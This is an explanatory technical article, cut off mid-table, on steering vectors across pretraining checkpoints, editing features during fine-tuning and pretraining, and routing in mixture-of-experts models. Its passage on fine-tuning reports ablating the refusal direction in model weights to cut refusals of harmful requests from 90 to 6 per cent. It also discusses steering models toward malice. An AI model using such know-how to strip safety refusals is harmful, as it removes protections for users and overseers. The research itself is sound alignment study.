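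In OLMo-3, the first working steering vectors appeared within 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The evil vector was close to its full effect by then, whereas the humour vector barely worked even at the end. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by making things nobody else could make, while the model steered with the evil vector wrote that Alex killed them. The real vectors moved the scores three to ten times as much as random directions and vectors built from shuffled labels, which had almost no effect. Steering may have been possible even earlier, but the first checkpoints couldn't write text coherent enough to yield a vector.

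"Steerable" here means that steering shifts the average score, not that it controls the model reliably. At the final checkpoint of pretraining, the evil vector raised the average score on sentences of this kind from 1.5 to about 12.7 out of 100.

Vectors from early checkpoints also worked on the final one and on the finished chat model, OLMo-3 Instruct, although later vectors were generally more effective there. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vector for the same trait, so adding one unit of such a vector adds about 0.3 units along the final direction and 0.95 units at right angles to it. Quite different directions can evidently produce similar behaviour. The researchers extracted three vectors for evil from a single OLMo-3 checkpoint, using descriptions, dialogues and stories. These had similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each could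 steer the kinds of text used to extract the others.

In Apertus, steering vectors worked from the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. Most transferred to the chat model, but vectors for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

### Emotions in CrystalCoder

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) examined six emotions in CrystalCoder, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They saved a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogues so that it could follow instructions. They then steered each fine-tuned checkpoint and had ChatGPT rate the intensity of the emotion in its answers.

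Steering towards anger had no notable effect until training was about 68 per cent complete, after which the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and more weakly, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before steering could produce it.

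She and her colleagues found something similar with directions meant to improve answers to factual and commonsense questions. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones. On two of the four question sets, it helped only at the last checkpoint.

Their explanation is that a vector can control a concept only once the concept is both present and linearly separable in the activations. They measured separability with the inner product between the emotion's direction and the activations on new examples. For anger, the scores looked like noise before 48 per cent of training, but exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers after 68 per cent. Their procedure therefore found no good direction early in training, though a different procedure might have.

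### Why the dates differ

Part of the gap could be due to the concepts and models, since the two studies had none in common and both found large differences between concepts. The methods also differ in ways that would widen the gap between the dates.

The steering strength is the most suspect part of the CrystalCoder experiment. Every vector was multiplied by 40 and added at each of the top ten layers, at all checkpoints, although elsewhere the paper gives about 10 as the factor with the most pronounced effect in this family of models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average activation has a length of 50 early in training and 400 later. An edit of 40 units would then be 80 per cent of the activation at first and 10 per cent later. The early checkpoint would write gibberish, which a judge would score as free of anger, and the late one would steer well. If CrystalCoder's activations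 changed as much as OLMo-3's did, the fixed factor alone could make steering seem to start working late in training.

She and colleagues also extracted the direction differently. They took the activation at the last token of each text, subtracted within pairs, and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most, which may not be the direction of their average. For the three invented bridge pairs used earlier, with differences (3, −1, 2), (5, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 0), the difference of means points along (0.95, 0, 0.32). Ordinary PCA, which first subtracts the mean, gives about (0.77, 0.63, 0.14), so it gives weight to the second number, which had nothing to do with bridges. She and colleagues note that mean differences can give similar separability scores, so the choice of method may not matter much.

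The ratings also favoured late checkpoints, because ChatGPT scored each answer against one from the finished, steered chat model, which counted as a perfect 10. A chatbot steered towards anger had to sound angry itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used an easier test. They counted any rise over the unsteered text, and a short passage about a cruel person was enough.

The early result is the better evidence that a usable direction can exist near the start of training, because it was tested against random and shuffled controls. The late result shows that a fixed steering method can fail for most of a training run.

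### Represented but not yet expressed

There may also be a real delay between representing something and being able to say it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this in Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints. Training changes both the final vector *r* and the stored vector $u_y$ that scores token *y*. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

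$$\Delta(r \cdot u_y) = \Delta r \cdot u_y + r \cdot \Delta u_y + \Delta r \cdot \Delta u_y.$$

He and colleagues separated the parts by scoring *r* from one checkpoint with the stored vectors of another. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". With the final checkpoint's stored vectors, the same *r* gave "are" the higher score. The model at step 1,000 had already computed that the subject was plural, but its own stored vectors didn't yet turn this into a higher score for "are".

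The effect of a steering edit on a token's score also depends on that token's stored vector. If the vectors for "bridge" and "span" have not settled, steering along even a good bridge direction will not make those tokens more likely. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues more generally that a model can represent a concept without its direction being aligned with the output, in which case difference-of-means steering has no effect.

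However, the delay at the output seems too short to explain the CrystalCoder result, because Pythia's stored vectors reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through pretraining. The timing also depends on the training settings. In small models trained from scratch, with one run per setting, raising only the learning rate of the stored vectors closed the gap sooner and barely changed the final loss.

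Percentages like these are hard to compare across models. Pythia's whole pretraining used about 300 billion tokens, while 1.4 per cent of Apertus's pretraining is 210 billion.

### What later training does to steerability

OLMo-3 Instruct goes through three more stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that can be checked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied their pretraining vectors after each stage. SFT weakened only the impolite vector, probably because the example answers are polite. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened during DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little.

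The evil vector had more effect after SFT than before. The researchers attribute this to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but the vectors in this test came from the base model. The chat format could be responsible, or the steering strengths, which they tuned separately for chat models. Those strengths also make it harder to interpret the finding that Apertus's chat model suppressed most traits less than OLMo-3's did. For impoliteness, the edit was 0.15 times the activation length in the Apertus base model and 0.7 times in the chat model.

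Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, used a different method to compare the training stages of OLMo-3 7B. The method trains a small adapter that changes how the weights transform activations. The adapter learns from the contrast between "honest" and "dishonest" in template sentences, and is then tested on whether it changes yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas. Leaving aside some weighting, the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose 20 of 100 answers about honesty flip the right way and 5 the wrong way, while 10 answers to unrelated control questions also flip. The net gain is 15, so precision is 15/(15 + 10) = 0.6, recall is 15/100 = 0.15, and the score is 0.24, or 24 out of 100. Clark tested the Instruct branch and the Think branch, which trains on reasoning.

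| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| After DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Final model | 0.3 | 6.4 |

The data are too weak to support Clark's suggestion that safety training adds filters that block steering, while training on reasoning preserves a more flexible internal structure. All the scores are tiny, and Clark's results typically vary by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, about as much as the largest gap in the table. The base model scored 0, but this may only mean that it couldn't follow the test, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues did steer OLMo-3 base checkpoints. In both studies, steering tends to get weaker at DPO, at least for the traits that DPO discourages.

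### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

To see when individual features appear during training, researchers need to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints, which ordinary SAEs make difficult. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) explains that an SAE trained separately on each checkpoint learns its own set of features, and these sets can't be compared directly.

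A crosscoder avoids this by reading the activations of several checkpoints on the same text. It computes one shared value for each feature but keeps a separate decoder for each checkpoint. For checkpoint *t* with activation $x^{(t)}$,

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W^{(t)}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = W^{(t)}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{(t)}_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The length of a feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present there, and its direction can change from one checkpoint to the next.

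Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of two Pythia models. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and usually persisted once formed. At about the same step, most feature directions shifted sharply, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. A vector taken from step 500 would therefore add almost nothing along the same feature's direction at step 5,000. After this shift, the directions rotated more slowly and stayed recognisably similar until the end of training.

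More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31, across 100 features). Features that respond to the previous word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most that depend on the wider context appeared between about 10,000 and 100,000. Bayazit and colleagues traced grammatical features in three 1-billion-parameter models and found that some matter only during part of training. In Pythia, a feature for compound nouns helped the model make verbs agree with their subjects after 4 billion tokens, but not after 1 billion or at the end of training.

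#### Topics

*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), by Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, comes closest to tracing how topic features develop during training. They ran exam questions through 25 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and recorded which features for nine school and university subjects became active. Fewer than 3 per cent were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 per cent were active at the end of training. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the start, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

 

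These dates are unreliable evidence of when the model learned the subjects. The SAE came from the last checkpoint, so a feature that looks absent earlier may have been present in another direction. The feature labels also match the subjects only loosely. Two of the three features that best matched "history" were labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence" and "Comparative Analysis". Economics and business shared their best-matching feature, yet one counts as an early subject and the other as a late one. Sawmya and colleagues measured only whether features were active and did no steering.

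How often a subject comes up in the training data may be a better guide. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. They tested whether one linear formula could describe how a model gets from any musician to the right instrument, and whether using that formula to edit the activation for Miles Davis made the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet. In OLMo 7B, such edits worked almost every time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, whose checkpoints the researchers could follow, it made no difference how early in pretraining a relation reached the threshold.

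These are relations between facts, so we can't apply the same thresholds to topics. But the thresholds suggest that a direction for football will be usable long before one for medieval bridge-building. None of these studies steered a topic at successive checkpoints, so nobody knows how large the gap is.

### Working with a series of checkpoints

An engineer should recompute the direction at each checkpoint, or at least retest the old one. This is easier for a topic than for a trait, because the contrasting texts can come from books and websites rather than from the model. The same texts can be reused at every checkpoint. Comparing each new direction with the last shows how fast it is changing. In OLMo-3, persona vectors moved most in the early part of pretraining, so later checks can be further apart.

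At checkpoints too early in training to write coherent answers, the engineer can measure how much the edit raises the probability of words about bridges, compared with a random direction of the same size. If the edit has no effect, the direction may be poor, or the checkpoint's output vectors may not yet match it. Scoring the edited final vector with a later checkpoint's output vectors, as He and colleagues did with unedited final vectors, would help distinguish these two explanations.

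The steering strength also needs recalibrating between checkpoints, even when it is set relative to the activation length. In Apertus, steering along the evil vector at a strength of 0.5 made the text incoherent at checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 for those checkpoints and 0.5 for later ones.

An SAE trained on one checkpoint may not fit another, even if it still produces plausible feature values. Before reusing one, the engineer should check how well it reconstructs the new activations, whether the bridge feature still fires on texts about bridges, and whether amplifying that feature still makes the model mention bridges. If the SAE fails these checks, the engineer can either train a new one and match its features to the old ones, or train a crosscoder on all the checkpoints together. A crosscoder needs activations from every checkpoint, so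 it suits a finished training run better than one still in progress.

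## Changing a feature's strength while training continues

Once a checkpoint has a usable bridge direction, an engineer could turn the feature up or down at that point, hoping to end with a model that knows more or less about bridges. The engineer can either save the edit permanently into the weights or keep it on while training continues and remove it at the end. Saving the edit shifts the model's topic preference but teaches it nothing. Keeping the edit on changes what the weights learn, though usually in the opposite direction to the edit.

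### Saving the edit into the weights

A layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix *W*, which turns an input *z* into the output *Wz*. To add $\alpha v$ at every token, the layer has to write

$$Wz + \alpha v,$$

so the steering vector becomes an ordinary bias. The constant cannot go into *W* itself, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, point out, because everything that comes out of *W* depends on the input. A model without a bias at that point needs a new one. It also has to feed straight into the residual stream. Wu and colleagues show that a bias placed inside a layer, before a nonlinear function, receives different gradients from a steering vector.

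Ablating depends on the activation, so it does fit into the matrix:

$$W' = W - v v^{\top} W, \qquad W'z = Wz - (v \cdot Wz)\,v.$$

If the engineer changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream in this way, the model can no longer write anything along *v*.

The saved model behaves like the steered model but needs no extra code at run time. Because the bias is the same at every token, it can make mentions of bridges more likely everywhere, but it cannot add facts that are missing from the weights.

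Two results seem to contradict this. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one added vector per layer. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen base model from 0.63 to 73.84 per cent, while training all the weights raised it to 78.91 per cent. An instruction-tuned Llama went from 66.03 to 87.22 per cent with either method. Sinii and colleagues think the training amplified skills that the models already had. Some of the base model's gain probably came from learning to format its answers, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box.

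The other result is a narrow exception. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models learned that a codename such as "City 12345" stood for London, and a trained vector added only at the codename's last token could store that association. A vector can therefore store a new fact if it is added in one place. Storing many facts this way would take a separate vector for each name, which would be a lookup table rather than a change in one feature's strength.

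#### Training on after saving

Later training can also reverse the effect of a saved edit. Glass and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the weights of five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models for 1,024 steps on a general dataset in which only about 0.1 per cent of the answers were refusals, and the rate rose back to 61 per cent. Yet the fine-tuning had undone only about 0.4 per cent of the edit to the weights, so the models were now refusing through a different mechanism.

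An edit for shorter answers held up in three of the five models, and little in the data worked against it. General pretraining text mentions bridges only so often, and further training on it would presumably bring a model with a saved bridge edit back towards mentioning them about that often.

### A one-number model of an edit during training

The effect of keeping an edit on is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose the model predicts its training text best when later layers receive 3 units along the bridge direction. The weights currently supply *w* = 0.5, and the engineer adds *e*. The loss and the training step are

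$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - w - e)^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(3 - w - e),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With no edit and $\eta$ = 0.5, the weights go from 0.5 to 1.75, then 2.375, and approach 3. With 2 units added, later layers already receive 2.5, so the shortfall is only 0.5. The weights go to 0.75, then 0.875, and approach 1. When the engineer removes the edit, the model has 1 unit of the feature, where ordinary training would have given it 3.

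With clamping, by contrast, later layers receive the clamped value whatever the weights produce, so a small change in *w* does not affect the loss. No gradient passes along the direction, and the weights stay at 0.5. The same is true of ablation.

| Edit during training | What the weights supply afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Add 2 | 1 |
| Add 4 | −1 |
| Subtract 2 | 5 |
| Clamp or ablate | 0.5 |

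An engineer who wants more of a feature should therefore subtract it during training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes steering towards an unwanted concept so that training doesn't build it into the weights, and steering against a wanted one so that training builds in more of it. If the engineer leaves the edit in place after training, the total comes to 3 in every case except clamping, so the edit has no net effect.

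This simplified model omits several effects. Training may stop before the weights settle. Later layers can learn to compensate for a constant offset, and the feature's direction can rotate between checkpoints. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, so the weights cannot always reproduce or cancel a steering edit exactly. Most importantly, other directions may be able to produce the same behavior.

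The required feature strength also varies from text to text. Suppose texts about bridges need 3 units and all others need 0. If the engineer adds 2 everywhere during training, the weights learn to supply 1 on bridge texts and −2 on the rest. The difference is still 3, so the model distinguishes bridge texts as well as before. The result is the same as training the model normally and then subtracting 2. In this idealised case, adding a constant vector during training only has the effect of ordinary steering with the sign reversed, which affects topic preference.

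### Preventative steering

The closest experiments use character traits. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, introduced preventative steering, which adds the vector for a bad trait while the model is fine-tuned on data that would teach it that trait, then removes the vector afterwards. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 4,681 malicious chat answers, both with and without adding the "evil" vector, multiplied by two, at layer 20. A judge model then scored the malice of new answers from 0 to 100.

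The fine-tuned model scored 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it. The activations moved as the one-number model predicts. Along the evil direction, they lay 5.7 units above the original model's after ordinary fine-tuning, and 7.0 units below after fine-tuning with the vector and then removing it.

A drop below the starting point should happen only when the edit supplies more than the data require, like adding 4 in the table. The edit did so here, because the experiment used a strength of 2, while the model before any fine-tuning predicted the malicious answers best at 0.75. Consistent with this, the gradient along the evil direction pushed toward more of the trait at low strengths and toward less of it above about 0.75.

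The sizes of the effects fit less well. At a strength of 1, where the vector already overshoots, training should make the weights less evil than before, yet the model scored 63.3. Even at a strength of 2, the trained model had far less of the direction than the original but was much more malicious, so it must have learned much of the trait in some other form.

The reduction in malice depended on which vector was used. A random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the malice in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95 per cent. But the malice vector also hindered unrelated learning. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a model trained without the vector wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals, while one trained with it wrote only 50.8 per cent that way. Adding a bridge vector might likewise slow the learning of other things in the same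 texts.

#### Side effects on refusal

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that the intended effect can be smaller than the side effects. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate (make things up), while adding the hallucination vector at strengths up to 3. At the highest strength, the models still expressed the trait at 70 per cent or above. But the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama. Scores on the MMLU exam barely changed, so a test of general ability would not have detected this side effect.

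The hallucination data had first made the models much more compliant, so the drop may mainly reflect steering preventing that damage rather than an improvement in safety. Each figure comes from a single run, and with the sycophancy vector the safety tests gave conflicting results about whether a model had become safer.

#### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can work similarly to the vector. In inoculation prompting, the engineer puts an instruction such as "be malicious" before the training examples and leaves it out after training. Because the instruction already elicits malicious behavior, training is less likely to make the model malicious in general.

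Grant and colleagues chose strengths at which both methods interfered about equally with learning capital letters. Inoculation, with three prompts used at random, lowered the malice score to 31.6, almost the same as the vector did, but it worked differently. They measured the cosine between the trait direction and the push that training exerts on the activations. A positive value means that training pushes towards more of the trait.

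| | No defence | Inoculation | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push along the evil direction | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |
| Prediction loss on the malicious answers | 3.703 | 3.358 | 3.968 |
| Change in activations along the direction after training | +5.7 | +2.2 | −7.0 |

Inoculation made the malicious answers easier to predict and removed most of training's push toward the trait, while the vector made them harder to predict and reversed that push. The vector could therefore also remove a trait that was already there. When the researchers continued training an already malicious model, adding the vector left it 61 points less malicious than ordinary training did, compared with 0.7 points for inoculation. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt did somewhat better than with the random three, but still much worse than the vector.

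### When the model learns by another route

According to the one-number model, blocking the gradient along a direction should stop the weights from learning the feature. Grant and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the gradient that lay along the evil direction, at every layer and every token, while leaving the activations alone. After one pass through the data, the model scored 89.6, against 90.0 with the full gradient. Forcing that part of the gradient to push against the trait lowered the score to 0.5, so the direction does matter, but blocking the gradient along it wasn't enough to keep the model from learning the trait.

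A second number accounts for this. Suppose the weights supply an amount *a* along the edited direction and an amount *b* by other routes, with *a* starting at 0.5 and *b* at 0. The model predicts its training text best when the total is 3, and training changes both amounts equally fast.

| During training | *a* | *b* | Total after removing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3 |
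| Add 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Block the gradient only | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Clamp to 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Blocking the feature's gradient leaves the other routes to make up the whole shortfall, so the model still learns the trait. Ablating the feature could even backfire, because the other routes also compensate for its absence, and the feature then returns when the ablation ends. Clamping the feature to the level the data require avoids both problems because the model has nothing left to learn. These figures may not hold for real models, but they show why the clamp's value matters as well as the blocked gradient.

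#### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Ablating during training has nonetheless worked in some cases. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (CAFT for short) describes a 2025 method for models that learn too much from narrow data. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code, for instance, can start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. The method works as follows:

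1. Find directions that the fine-tuning would use, either with an SAE or by applying PCA to the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction most, and pick out the unwanted concepts, such as violence or secrets.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on the same data while ablating those directions.
4. Run the finished model without any edit.

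With PCA directions, harmful answers fell by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples gave a worse trade-off, so the method did more than slow learning.

The researchers also used multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading clue always pointed to the right answer during training. In one, the correct pronoun matched both the grammar of the sentence and the stereotype of a profession. When they reversed the clue in the test, ablation raised accuracy from near 0 to near 100 per cent in some cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025), reports success in only 10 of 16 scenarios for a task that presented two questions at once, where the model had to learn which one to answer.

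Ablation changes what later layers receive and also blocks the gradient. The CAFT researchers tested each separately on the insecure-code models. In one model, changing the activations while letting the gradient through worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it did nothing, and blocking only the gradient recovered most of the full method's effect.

The first case may be a form of preventative steering, because zero isn't a neutral value in the residual stream. If a model's activations usually sit at −4 along a harmful direction, setting them to 0 moves them 4 units in that direction, and the weights then don't have to learn that shift. A further test supported this explanation. Adding a constant vector about three to five times the average size of the ablation also worked, but the two models needed opposite signs. In the model where changing the activations had been enough,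 the sign that worked matched the direction in which ablation already moved them.

An engineer can't be sure which way ablating a topic feature will push the model until someone measures the feature's usual value. The result also depends on finding every direction that could serve the same function, which is hard for a subject as broad as history.

### Facts and skills learned under an edit

The experiment that comes closest to testing knowledge used a vector for hallucination. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) suspected that teaching a model new facts would make it hallucinate more, because learning a fact and making one up both require the model to state something its earlier training did not support. They collected 1,000 facts from after the training cut-off of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, turned each into 20 short conversations, and fine-tuned the model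 on them. They then asked the model about each fact in new words.

| | New facts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93 |
| Vector added during fine-tuning, then removed | 79 |
| Vector subtracted from the finished model | 37 |

In the last two rows, the strength was just enough to bring hallucination back to its original level. In the idealised case above, adding a vector during training would have the same result as subtracting it afterwards. Here, adding it during training did much less damage than subtracting it afterwards, presumably because other weights could adapt to it.

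The model retained most of the facts after the edit was removed, which suggests that a model can learn facts while being steered. The edit still caused a loss of 14 percentage points. Because the edit was the same for all 1,000 facts, the experiment cannot show whether a vector for one subject would affect facts about that subject more than other facts.

Chen and Arditi also tried the method on two ordinary datasets, one of correct medical answers and one of answers the model had written itself. Neither would have given the model a bad trait. Adding the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination during training reduced both traits from their normal levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. The one-number model predicts this result when the weights already supply what the data require. This experiment is also the closest parallel to amplifying a topic during general training, and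 it suggests that a model trained with a bridge vector would afterwards mention bridges less than usual.

#### Better mathematics from a temporary vector

Editing activations during training can also free the weights to learn something else. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. For each problem, they computed the difference between the model's activations on the reference solution and on its own attempt. They turned the activations slightly towards the reference during training and did not edit them during testing.

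A small Qwen model fine-tuned with the edit averaged 62.75 per cent accuracy on school problems over three runs, compared with 58.81 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing the vectors with random noise lowered accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the activations along the vector, whereas fine-tuning with the edit shifted them almost at right angles to it (a cosine of about −0.05). As the one-number model would suggest, the weights had not learned the shift that the edit already supplied. Putting the vector back during testing made the results worse.

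Chen and colleagues think the vector supplied the style and format of the reference solutions, so training could focus on what made them correct. Their result is the most encouraging evidence that a temporary edit can improve what a model learns. But the gains were in reasoning, while programming tasks mostly improved little or not at all, and nobody measured knowledge by subject.

### Feeding features into pretraining

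All the experiments so far took place during fine-tuning. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, brought SAE features into pretraining itself. Their method, CoCoMix, uses an existing small model to help train a new one:

1. Run the training text through GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and through its SAE.
2. For each token, select the features that most influence GPT-2's prediction of the next token.
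3. Train the new model to predict these features from its own activations, as well as predicting the next token.
4. Compress the predicted features into one vector, and insert it after the token's own vector as an extra position for the remaining layers to read.

A CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters matched an ordinary model using 21.5 per cent fewer training tokens, in runs of up to 200 billion tokens. In runs of 20 billion tokens, CoCoMix raised average accuracy on five commonsense tests from 48.7 to 49.7 per cent. The small model could therefore help train a model about ten times its size.

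CoCoMix matches the baseline with 78.5 per cent of the tokens, but this saves computation only if each token takes less than about 1.27 times as much (1/0.785). The inserted vectors double the number of positions in every later layer, so by a rough count, inserting them with more than 27 per cent of the layers still to come would use up the whole saving. The gain doesn't come just from extra computation, because CoCoMix did better than inserting blank "pause" tokens, which took more computation.

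Tack and colleagues also tried adding the compressed vector to the activation, which is closer to steering. This helped, but less than inserting the vector did. Predicting the features without feeding them back gave a modest improvement, and feeding vectors in without training the model to predict features made little difference.

CoCoMix shows that features can be useful throughout pretraining, but it doesn't favour any subject. The selected features change from token to token, and the new model has to learn to produce them itself. An engineer could restrict the selection to features about chemistry, for example, and test whether the model learns more chemistry. Tack and colleagues similarly suggest leaving out unsafe concepts to improve safety, but have not tested this.

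### The case against editing: changing the data

The obvious way to make a model know more about bridges is to train it on more text about bridges. Any edit made at a checkpoint is worthwhile only if it works better than this extra training.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the two approaches for behaviour. They altered answers to 5 per cent of the prompts in a Llama model's training data to teach it a new habit. One such habit was bringing up goblins, a plain topic preference. They then tried to stop the model from learning each habit by steering towards it during training, by inoculation, by changing the reward, and by removing the tokens that carried it. All four methods reduced the habits substantially, but removing tokens worked less well overall. The researchers attribute this to most of the habits being diffuse, unlike goblins. Removing tokens was among the best methods for formatting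 habits such as bold text and emojis. It should also work well for topics that can be identified by particular words.

The CAFT researchers also think that adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better than ablation, and they recommend their method for when such data don't exist. *Patterning* (2026) calculates how to reweight the training data to produce a chosen internal structure, so even a model's features can be controlled without editing activations.

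Steering can also be used to generate training data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student model trained on number sequences written by a steered teacher model. Within 1,000 steps, the student's activations had shifted in much the same direction as the steering vector (a similarity above 0.5). As one would expect, amplifying a feature in the teacher strengthens it in the student. The student can pick up a tendency this way, but not a specific fact missing from the text, such as the year a bridge opened.

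There is one argument for expecting an edit to affect knowledge after all. When a matrix receives an activation *x* during training, one step of gradient descent changes it by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W\, x' = -\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x'),$$

where *g* is the gradient at the matrix's output and *x'* is an activation on some later text. The more *x* and *x'* overlap, the more the lesson affects the later text. Adding $\alpha v$ during training changes the overlap to $x \cdot x' + \alpha\,(v \cdot x')$. If $x \cdot x'$ is 10, $\alpha$ is 4 and the later text has 3 units of the bridge feature, the overlap rises from 10 to 22. An engineer who amplified the bridge feature only on bridge texts might thus make each lesson count about twice as much on later bridge texts.

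The rescaling before each layer would shrink this effect, which no experiment has measured. Even if the effect is real, it amounts to a higher learning rate on bridge texts, which an engineer can achieve more simply by repeating those texts or giving them more weight in the loss. Amplifying the feature on every text would be worse, because it would also tie what the model learns about cookery and tax law to the bridge direction.

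### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the proposal. In such a test, researchers would edit a topic's feature at a pretraining checkpoint, continue training, remove the edit and measure the model's knowledge by subject. Gradient routing and modular pretraining also target a model's knowledge by subject, but they direct what the model learns from chosen texts to chosen parts of the model, without changing a feature's strength.

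A fair test could start five runs from one checkpoint and train each on the same number of further tokens. One run would have no edit, one would amplify the bridge feature, one would suppress it, and one would add a random vector of the same size. The fifth would have no edit but would include more text about bridges. The texts should contain invented facts about bridges and about an unrelated subject, such as cheese, so that the facts could not have appeared in earlier training data.

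After removing every edit, the researchers would count how often each model mentions bridges and ask it about both sets of facts. If the amplified run mentions bridges less but answers both sets as well as the unedited run, the edit has changed only topic preference. If the edit changed knowledge, there would be a gap between the bridge and cheese scores that appears in neither the unedited run nor the random-vector run. Comparing the results with the run trained on more bridge text would then show whether the edit has any advantage over simply adding text.

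## Steering mixture-of-experts models

Most of the experiments so far used dense models, which use every weight to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MoE layer runs only a few of its sub-networks for a given token, and the token's activation determines which ones. Steering an MoE model can therefore change what the sub-networks receive, which of them run, or both.

### Inside an MoE layer

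An MoE layer holds many MLPs where a dense layer holds one. These alternative MLPs are the experts, and a small matrix *W*, the router, picks a few of them for each token:

1. The router multiplies the activation *h* by *W*, which gives every expert a score.
2. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. A softmax over the kept scores turns them into weights that add up to 1.
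4. The chosen experts process *h*, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

With *S* for the set of chosen experts and $E_j$ for expert *j*, the scores, weights and output are

$$r = Wh, \qquad g_j = \frac{\exp(r_j)}{\sum_{i \in S}\exp(r_i)}, \qquad y = \sum_{j \in S} g_j\,E_j(h) + \sum_{s} E^{\text{shared}}_s(h).$$

The last term covers shared experts, which only some models have and which run for every token regardless of the scores. For each token, the open model Mixtral runs 2 of the 8 experts in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is often used in experiments, runs 8 of 128 in each of its 48 layers, so about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time.

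### When a feature direction reaches the router

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them. For some token their scores are (2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0.2), so the first and second experts run, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. An engineer now adds $\alpha v$ to the activation before it reaches the router. Leaving aside rescaling, the scores become

$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha\,Wv.$$

If each unit of *v* shifts the scores by (0, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4), the third expert replaces the second at a strength of 2, and neither original expert runs at a strength of 5.

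| Strength | Scores | Experts that run |
|---|---|---|
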